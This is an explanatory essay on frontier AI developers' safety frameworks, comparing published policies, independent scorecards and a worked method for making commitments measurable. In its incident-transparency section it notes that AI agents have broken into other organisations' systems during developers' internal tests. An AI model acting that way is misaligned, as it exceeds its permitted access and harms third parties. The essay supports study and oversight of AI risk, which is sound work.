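# What a frontier AI developer's governance framework should commit to, and how its commitments become measurable

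## What a developer's governance framework is

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its governance framework is a document describing how it will look for severe risks from those models, which findings will make it act, what it will then do, and who in the company decides. The developer writes and publishes the document and can change it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

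Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, partly because safety work competes with product work for people and money. Anthropic describes its published safety goals as a "forcing function" for tasks that can run against its "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The other motive was to influence rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible, and job candidates and customers then press its rivals to copy it. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in that account, though other companies did follow Anthropic's lead.

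### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19 of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic defined a series of capability levels and the protections, called AI Safety Levels, that each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It also accepted some procedural duties, such as appointing an officer to run the policy. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, "a living document" on how it would track and protect against catastrophic risks.

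Only a few companies had protocols of this kind before May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit and agreed to publish their own. Four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025), so at least eight of the twenty that had agreed to do so had not yet produced a document that METR counted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives the number twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. It adds that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

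The companies have never agreed on a name for the document, or for the level of ability that triggers action.

| Developer | Its name for the framework | Its term for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability or usage threshold |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High and Critical capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels |
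| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high and critical risk levels |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical Capability Thresholds |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Quantitative thresholds |

The remaining companies on METR's list are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same name as Microsoft's, to explain how its practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", and that framework covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its main policy.

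### The if-then clause

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. If a model reaches a stated capability, then stated safeguards must be in place, or work on the model stops. An invented clause makes the form plain:

> If a new model solves 60 or more of the 100 problems in our cyberattack test, we will not release it until outside specialists have spent 200 hours trying to get past its safeguards and have failed.

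The "if" half specifies an ability, a test of that ability and a threshold. The "then" half sets a standard for the safeguards and delays release until they meet it. The clause still lets the company train the model and use it internally. A stricter company would add a second trigger, perhaps at 90 problems, that also stopped training.

OpenAI has a two-step arrangement of roughly this sort. When a model reaches the High threshold in some area, OpenAI must have suitable security while developing it and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot mitigate the risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting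 development in eight.

The conditional form lets people agree on what to do if a dangerous model arrives without agreeing on when it will. It also lets a company put off the most expensive safeguards until it has a model that needs them. But how strictly the commitment binds the company depends on its wording. The invented clause uses numbers, while real ones more often use phrases like "significantly help" or "sufficiently minimize", which leave the company to judge its own case. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is young. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores.

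Anthropic, which started the practice, has since moved away from its plainest form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed that. The current text has a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a developer who pauses alone may hand the lead to whoever has the weakest protections, and leave the world less safe.

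An appendix still contains a stronger if-then promise, with an added condition. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, then it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances. For anyone trying to hold the company to this promise, though, whether it applies now depends partly on what Anthropic knows and believes about other companies.

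### The working parts and the vocabulary

A framework has four parts: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The easiest way to see how they fit together is to follow one risk through version 3.4.

Anthropic starts by finding risks, which means deciding which routes to catastrophe, called threat models, to study. One is that an AI system might significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The company then analyses the risks by testing what its models can do and weighing the results, which it sets out in a Risk Report every three to six months. It treats this danger with measures that include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), special access for trusted users, payments to outsiders who discover ways around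 the screening, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). Governing covers the people and procedures. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is good enough for the company to proceed. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with an oversight role.

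All such documents share several terms, which companies use loosely. A *safeguard* is any technical or organisational measure that lowers risk, so the classifiers and the weight security both count. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. An *indicator* is a measurable proxy for something harder to observe. In the invented clause, the score out of 100 is a *key risk indicator* because it is a proxy for the danger, and the 200 hours of failed attacks are a *key control indicator* because they are a proxy for how well the safeguard works.

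The remaining terms concern how much a company has promised. A *principle* states a general aim but sets no test of whether anyone met it. Anthropic's intention that its Risk Reports be "direct, candid, and informative" is a principle. A *commitment* states that a named party will do a specified thing under specified conditions. Anthropic's promise to publish those reports every three to six months is a commitment, and anyone can check it against the publication dates.

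A *measurable objective* also needs an indicator, a target value, a deadline and a stated source of evidence. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that accompanies the policy, included one. In February 2026 the company set out to become at least as good at breaking its own chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws.) The deadline was January 1, 2027, and the evidence was to be a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on October 6, after a comparison with bounties that the company ran between April 20 and September 11.

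Anthropic assessed its own work there, and it had said in advance that roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". A goal or promise can be measurable without being binding, or the reverse, so it helps to ask separately whether it binds the developer and whether it is specific enough to check.

### The versions in force in late 2026

Anthropic's policy is in its ninth version, and five of the nine date from 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists the first eight on its policy page, from version 1.0 to version 3.3 of May 26, 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and appears to have remained in effect through the autumn. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of November 12, Zinner (2026) still worked from version 3.4 and found nothing on the policy page more recent than the August Risk Report.

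In a roadmap of October 19, Anthropic planned a further framework, on the pace of AI development, by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, notes that this is well short of the 60 to 90 days he recommended in the same essay. Amodei presents the company's new measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

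The latest confirmed text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated April 15, 2025. The company was still applying the framework on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI may have revised the text since.

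Google DeepMind's current version is even less certain. The last confirmed version of its Frontier Safety Framework is 3.0, which METR listed in December 2025. Google DeepMind may have replaced it since, given that Anthropic issued five versions of its own framework in the following seven months.

### Could an outsider tell?

Suppose the company with the invented clause releases a model and announces that it kept its commitment. To confirm this, an outsider would need the test score, some assurance that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability, confirmation that the tested model was the one on sale, and the specialists' record of their 200 hours. The company holds all of this information. *Verification* means that someone other than the party that made a commitment checks whether that party kept it. The useful question about any clause in any framework is whether an outsider could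 do this.

A recent case suggests how hard that can be even with a number in the text and a reviewer with inside access. Under version 3.4, one way for Anthropic to reach its threshold for automated research is if AI progress runs at double its normal pace, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In its August Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR then examined a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic nonetheless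 leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts behind that kind of judgement. Investors could not learn from the filing which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

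## What a framework should commit to, and what published frameworks contain

Outsiders can hold a company only to what it has put in writing. METR compared the twelve published policies, found nine recurring elements, such as capability thresholds and rules for updating the policy, and counted how many companies include each. The count shows which topics companies address, but a company can address a topic without promising anything definite.

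*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored how much each company commits to. It rated the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 ratings. A company earned 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

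Their criteria come from a model framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. Under this framework, companies decide in advance how much risk they will accept, measure themselves against that limit, and have independent reviewers check the result. The comparison with those industries is imperfect, because they improved their safety practices over decades by learning from accidents. A developer whose model helped someone start a pandemic might not get a second chance, so it has to settle more of its framework before anything goes wrong.

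### The list of contents

The minimum commitments below combine METR's elements with SaferAI's criteria. The right-hand column shows how many of the twelve policies contained the matching element in December 2025; a dash means METR did not count it.

| Item | Minimum commitment | Policies with this element, per METR |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Name the risks covered and give a reason for each major risk left out | – |
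| Unknown risks | Search for new kinds of danger before each major release and add them to the list | – |
| Risk tolerance | State how severe a harm the company has in mind and the highest probability of it that it will accept | – |
| Thresholds | State which finding triggers stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Test frequency | Test before release and at fixed intervals afterwards, drawing out the model's full ability | 9 for frequency, 7 for full ability |
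| Safeguards | Specify in advance what each threshold requires and how well it must work | 11 for weight security, 12 for deployment |
| Halting | Stop if the required safeguards are not ready | 9 for deployment, 8 for development |
| Decision rights | Name who decides, who must be consulted and who can overrule | 12, for accountability of any kind |
| Audit | Have an independent party check compliance every year and publish its own findings | Included in accountability |
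| Incident reporting | Tell a named authority about serious incidents by a stated deadline | – |
| Publication | Publish test results and the reasons for each major release decision | – |
| Amendment | Keep old versions public, with dated changes and the reason for each | 12 |

### Finding risks and deciding how much to accept

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four types of risk. The most common are cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Most companies do not explain their selection, so readers cannot tell whether a company studied a missing risk and dismissed it or never considered it. Cohere does explain that it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the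 research on them methodologically immature, which gives readers a reason they can dispute.

A fixed list also goes out of date. All twelve companies scored 0% or 10% on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has identified. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, might reveal some, but neither describes a process designed to do so. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on looking for new risks after release. Meta scored highest, at 50%, because it plans workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios.

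Working out how a risk would unfold is also more useful than just naming it. Meta scored 41% for this and xAI 31%. Meta publishes scenarios such as an automated attack on a fully patched corporate network, and xAI lists five critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. No company publishes estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios are.

The same gap appears in risk tolerance, where Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Several companies describe how severe an outcome they have in mind. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But neither company specifies what probability of such an event it would accept. With invented numbers, a complete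 tolerance might read, "We accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that our models contribute to an event that kills 1,000 people."

A company that does not state its risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards. Outsiders cannot see or challenge that tolerance, and they will not notice if the company later loosens it. The companies' best defence is that nobody can yet estimate the relevant probabilities well, and Stelling and colleagues accept that risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. This is a better reason for omitting a number than for omitting a description. Meta scored 75% for describing its tolerance in words, by listing the outcomes it must prevent, while four companies scored below 25% for their descriptions.

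### Testing, safeguards and stopping

Thresholds specify when a concern requires action. Eight companies scored 10% or less on stating thresholds in numbers instead of vague phrases like "meaningful uplift". Most companies also track only their own models, and nine scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes that affect the danger, such as attackers becoming more skilled or finding it cheaper to get harmful help from a model.

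Regular testing matters because a model can become more capable after training, when users fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Anthropic scored 100% for scheduling tests by both elapsed time and added computing power. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. METR had found some provision on the timing of tests in nine of the twelve policies, but seven companies scored 10% or less, so at least four mention when they will test without committing to much of a schedule. Five companies scored 0% on showing that their testers try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out a model's abilities, while OpenAI scored 90%.

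Among safeguards, scores vary most on security against theft. Amazon came first with 74%, for almost three pages of detail that include named encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%, as did Naver. On safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for first at 40%. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for these safeguards, such as the largest share of attacks allowed to get past the filters. Measures against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6% and a top score of 30% for OpenAI.

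Companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of specifying it now. This is understandable when the science is at an early stage, but the company will then decide what counts as sufficient when it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it. The same commercial pressure makes a halting condition necessary, since safeguards are optional if a company can proceed without them. No company scored above 50% on the halting condition item.

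### Who decides, who checks and who hears about it

Companies do best on their procedures for development and deployment decisions, where nine scored at least 50%. They do much worse at appointing someone to challenge those decisions. Nine companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, which was also the median score. Only Anthropic has a dedicated post, its Responsible Scaling Officer, for which it scored 75%. Risk managers distinguish people who make decisions from people who advise on and challenge them, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which group the officer belonged to. This is a weakness because an officer who approves a release is poorly placed to challenge it independently.

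G42 scored 90% because it was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. OpenAI also scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI scored 50% for challenging management, because its leaders can decide without the group. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for risk oversight by the board. Anthropic scored 25% for board oversight but 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because it was the only company with a clear oversight body beyond its board.

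Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%. External audit was more common. G42 scored 90% for promising annual audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, which would check whether it followed its procedures but not whether the safeguards worked. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Without that promise, a company could remove an auditor's most important finding from the report.

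Reporting incidents lets regulators respond and helps other developers fix the same fault. Companies have written mostly about their internal response. NVIDIA scored 75% for commitments that include regular safety drills, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. Incidents also go unreported if employees are afraid to speak. Anthropic scored 90% for anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, while eight companies scored 10% or less.

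Scores for publishing test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft with 64% each. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments about certain dangerous models but did not commit to informing the public.

Every policy provides for its own revision, and it should, given how quickly the technology changes. But readers need a way to tell a correction from a retreat. In a July 10, 2026 entry on its public roadmap, Anthropic explains that it replaced a rule for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, the document on how its models should behave. The old rule allowed 90 days after a relevant internal change, and the new one ties the public text to the latest version used in training. Anyone can compare the two rules and judge the change. By contrast, xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework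 from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack.

### How the twelve companies scored

Stelling and colleagues gave the four dimensions equal weight in the overall score. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Overall |
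|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
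| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **17%** | **16%** | **18%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **75%** | **54%** | **28%** | **47%** | **51%** |

The low absolute scores, from 8% to 34%, are not very informative because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice, and AI risk management is only a few years old. Companies could reach 51%, nearly three times the median, by adopting provisions from one another's published frameworks. This peer ceiling is harder for them to dismiss because some developer has already published each provision behind it.

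The largest gap is in governance, where the ceiling is 55 percentage points above the median. Governance provisions are also the easiest to copy, because appointing a risk officer or hiring an auditor requires money and a willingness to be contradicted, but no scientific advance.

The ceiling for risk analysis, however, is probably too low. It equals OpenAI's score of 28%, yet other companies scored higher than OpenAI on several criteria within that dimension. Meta scored higher on risk tolerance, for example, and G42 scored 90% on its standards for security, where OpenAI scored 10%. A composite of every company's best provisions should therefore exceed 28%, and the overall ceiling of 51% should rise with it. The paper's text puts the risk analysis ceiling at 30%, but that has the same problem because it equals the score the text gives Meta. Correcting the ceiling would strengthen the argument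 that companies could do much better by copying one another.

### Text, practice and later versions

These scores measure what companies wrote. A careful company with a terse framework can score below a careless one with a detailed framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Companies can also earn credit for inadequate provisions, such as a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model or an audit by someone who lacks the expertise to do it.

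Every score depends on human judgement. One researcher rated the first three dimensions, another rated governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion, which is the difference between 25% and 50%. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores so that readers can check them. It also disclosed that SaferAI had contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, so that placing warrants particular caution.

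Some of the frameworks have also changed since the team scored them. The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and finished before version 3.0 appeared in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, lists the versions in force on June 3, 2026, for five of the twelve companies. Google DeepMind had moved to version 3.1 on April 17. Meta had added a second document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, whose version 2 dates from April 7 and covers loss of control as well as cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework was still the one from April 2025 and xAI's the one from August 2025, so the scores for those two were probably the least out of date.

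Nobody has rescored Anthropic on the same criteria, and the revision could move its result either way. Its 50% for halting rested partly on a promise to pause training, which the company has since made conditional on its lead over competitors. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review, covering how to select reviewers, when they get access and what they should cover, while version 2.2 offered only a review of procedure. SaferAI also left out Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which it judged less comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, that document covers cyberattack and harmful manipulation, while version 3.2 of the main policy set no capability threshold for cyberattack, so scoring only one of the documents would give an incomplete picture of what Anthropic has promised.

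### A second set of grades

The latest edition of the Index, Summer 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, only one of which concerns frameworks. Seven outside experts each reviewed the evidence in their own fields, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the nine companies also appear in SaferAI's study.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
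|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The other four are the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. None has published a framework, and none got better than a D- overall.

Both assessments rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and xAI lowest of these five companies. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence as a reference. The experts did their own grading, though, and made similar criticisms. They found that companies rarely quantify their thresholds and that independent oversight is weak. They also noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its advisory group and that xAI has no defined decision-making authority.

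Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves it more discretion. One point means little on a scale that relies so much on judgement, and the institute's experts preferred Google DeepMind's approach to matching security levels to risks.

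More importantly, the Index also looks at conduct. Its reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also noted that OpenAI had completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use. This evidence fills part of the gap that SaferAI left. But the institute also relies on public documents and company answers to a survey, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators measure something other than careful practice. Companies get credit for completing its survey. They also get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, though a company could oppose that call and still manage its risks well.

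The Index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, a change that SaferAI's scores came too early to capture in full. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Anthropic still got the best framework grade, for the detail of its definitions, thresholds and threat models. A framework can become more detailed even as its central promise weakens, so this grade is compatible with the finding about pledges.

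### Should a framework cover everyday harms?

Most companies confine their frameworks to extreme events. Meta considers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, new because of AI, and either immediate in their effects or impossible to remedy. Cohere's framework instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. NVIDIA combines the two approaches, listing large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattack and weapons. Cohere scored 8% in SaferAI's study, the lowest result. Its scope may partly explain the score, since the study's criteria are designed for frameworks focused on catastrophic risk, a focus Cohere rejects.

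One argument for a narrow framework is that everyday harms produce complaints, data and lawsuits, and companies can correct their products in response. Courts can already make some of these harms expensive, as a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety shows. A catastrophe may give no such warning, so it needs a plan written in advance and staff who aren't occupied with the week's incidents. The if-then clause also suits dangers that appear when a model reaches a certain ability. It is less suited to harms such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, which can happen with models far below the frontier and depends heavily on how the company designs the product. Everyday harms are also hard to measure. The institute admits that benchmarks probably understate them and that many are difficult to attribute or to compare across companies.

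Those who want a wider scope can point to people who have already died. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and one of the Index's reviewers called the focus on a few dangerous capabilities "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Definitions of catastrophe can exclude such deaths however many there are. Anthropic's compliance framework, for instance, gives more than 50 deaths from a single incident as an example of the harm it covers. If a chatbot contributed to five suicides a month, the toll would reach 60 in a year, but no single incident would come near 50. Companies also choose their own scope, and a narrow one lets them present a product as safe without examining its most common harms. Finally, everyday harms let outsiders compare a company's response to a known fault with its promises within months, whereas its promises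 about a catastrophe may go untested for years.

The two sides are partly arguing about different clauses. The case for a narrow framework is strong for thresholds and halting conditions, which work best when they cover a few specific dangers. But it is no reason to exclude everyday harms from incident reporting, audit or publication, since a company can use the same procedures for a wrongful death as for a stolen model. A developer could therefore keep its thresholds and halting conditions narrow and apply the other three commitments to every serious harm. If it prefers to handle everyday harms in another document, as Anthropic does with its usage policy, the framework should name that document and the person responsible for it.

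## Turning a principle into a measurable objective

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We will be transparent about serious incidents." The company could stay silent about almost anything and still claim to have kept its word, because it has not defined an incident, a deadline or an audience. Making the commitment one that an outsider can check takes eight steps. The company states the principle, names the harm it wants to prevent, sets a risk tolerance, chooses an indicator, sets a target value for it, specifies the control that will meet the target, decides what evidence it will keep, and fixes a consequence for failure.

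### From the principle to a tolerance

The company has to name the harm early because being transparent could serve several purposes, which call for different reports to different readers. It might want to help researchers study how models misbehave, reassure customers, or warn organisations whose computers its models have broken into. The example here is warning those organisations. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, have broken into other organisations' systems during developers' internal tests. An organisation that doesn't know about the break-in can't fix the vulnerability that allowed it, and a criminal may find the same vulnerability.

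Next comes the tolerance. Where the severity of a harm is hard to put in numbers, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, would attach a numerical probability to a scenario described in words. That form suits the warning example:

> We accept no more than a 1% chance per year that someone exploits a weakness our models have found in another organisation's system before we tell that organisation about it.

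The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process.

### Choosing what to measure

A company could count dozens of things about its incidents, and the easiest to choose are those it already has data on. In *The Goal Question Metric Approach*, Basili, Caldiera and Rombach advise software engineers to start from a goal instead. Their method, first developed to evaluate defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, defines a goal by four parts: a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. The team then writes questions whose answers would show whether it is reaching the goal, and only then picks the data needed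 to answer each question.

In one example, a team wants to improve (purpose) the timeliness (issue) of handling change requests (object) from the project manager's viewpoint. One question is how fast the team handles requests now, which is measured by the average time, the spread, and the percentage of cases that exceed an upper limit. Another question is whether staff follow the documented process.

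For the incident principle, the goal might be to make warnings about break-ins more timely from the viewpoint of the organisation whose system the model entered. The viewpoint matters because a developer naturally counts from the day it learned of the break-in, while the victim counts from the day it happened. An upper limit on the delay matters too, because an average can hide a very late warning. If a company sends nine warnings after one day and a tenth after 100 days, its average is under 11 days.

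Basili and colleagues also accept subjective metrics, such as a manager's satisfaction, especially for work that is still informal or unstable. For example, a developer could ask the organisations it warned whether each warning was clear enough to act on.

Measures also differ in how directly they relate to the harm. An activity measure counts effort, such as the number of agent runs that staff searched for signs of a break-in. An auditor can easily confirm it and use it to spot obvious neglect, but a company can search a billion runs with a bad filter and find nothing. An output measure counts what the effort produced, such as warnings sent within 72 hours. The company largely controls this, so holding it to the measure is fair, although a warning sent on time can still be useless or go unread.

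An outcome measure tracks whether harm occurred, for example by counting how many victims fixed a security flaw before anyone else exploited it. The public cares most about outcomes, but they depend partly on luck and on how quickly the victims react. Serious harms are also rare enough that a clean record over a year or two proves little. An output is therefore usually the best basis for a commitment. Activity data can then show whether the company was trying, and outcome data can show whether the output is doing any good.

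### Pairing the risk with its control

A target of 72 hours is arbitrary unless the company can justify it. Campos and colleagues set targets by pairing a key risk indicator with a key control indicator. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must maintain a specified level of security. The example's risk tolerance is based on $500 million in damage and a 1% chance per year. Once a company sets any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, those two determine the third.

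The break-in example is simple enough to show the arithmetic. The risk indicator is the number of break-ins over 12 months, and the control indicator is the average number of days between a break-in and the warning. Assume, purely for illustration, that on each day a victim remains unaware there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone exploits the weakness. The yearly risk is then roughly:

> break-ins × average days before the warning × 1/10,000

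A tolerance of 1% gives the company a budget of 100 unwarned days a year, spread over all its victims.

| Break-ins in 12 months (key risk indicator) | Longest acceptable average delay (key control indicator) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 days |
| 10 | 10 days |
| 20 | 5 days |
| 50 | 2 days |

A company that takes 14 days to find a break-in and three more to send the warning takes 17 days per case. Five cases in a year total 85 days, which is within the limit, but a sixth would bring the total to 102 and exceed it. The company must then either find and report break-ins faster or keep its agents off the internet. Campos and colleagues apply the same rule to development in general, which must stop if the company can't meet the required control threshold. Because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, they expect that a company will often have to take its safeguards as given and limit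 what its models can do.

The weak point is the assumed daily chance of 1 in 10,000. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, five break-ins at 17 days each would carry a risk of about 8% a year, far above the tolerance. Campos and colleagues admit that it remains difficult to quantify the link between indicators and risk, and they suggest structured surveys of experts. A panel might estimate, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The estimate would still be an opinion, but a critic who disagreed could see exactly which number to dispute and what would follow from changing it.

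Other risks need other controls. For model theft, the control indicator might be a security level that outsiders have audited. For misuse, it might be the number of conversations per month in which users get past the safeguards.

### What the ISO standard adds

For the remaining steps, which concern proof and consequences, companies can borrow from ordinary management standards. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly published standard 42001 for organisations that build, provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). *AI objectives and planning to achieve them*, a summary by the compliance vendor Cyberday, says that clause 6.2 requires objectives to be measurable whenever feasible, and that each needs a documented plan with actions, resources, responsible people, deadlines and metrics. ISO 27001, the sister standard for information security, has a matching clause, which High Table's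 *ISO 27001 Clause 6.2 Information Security Objectives and Planning to Achieve Them* quotes as "measurable (if practicable)".

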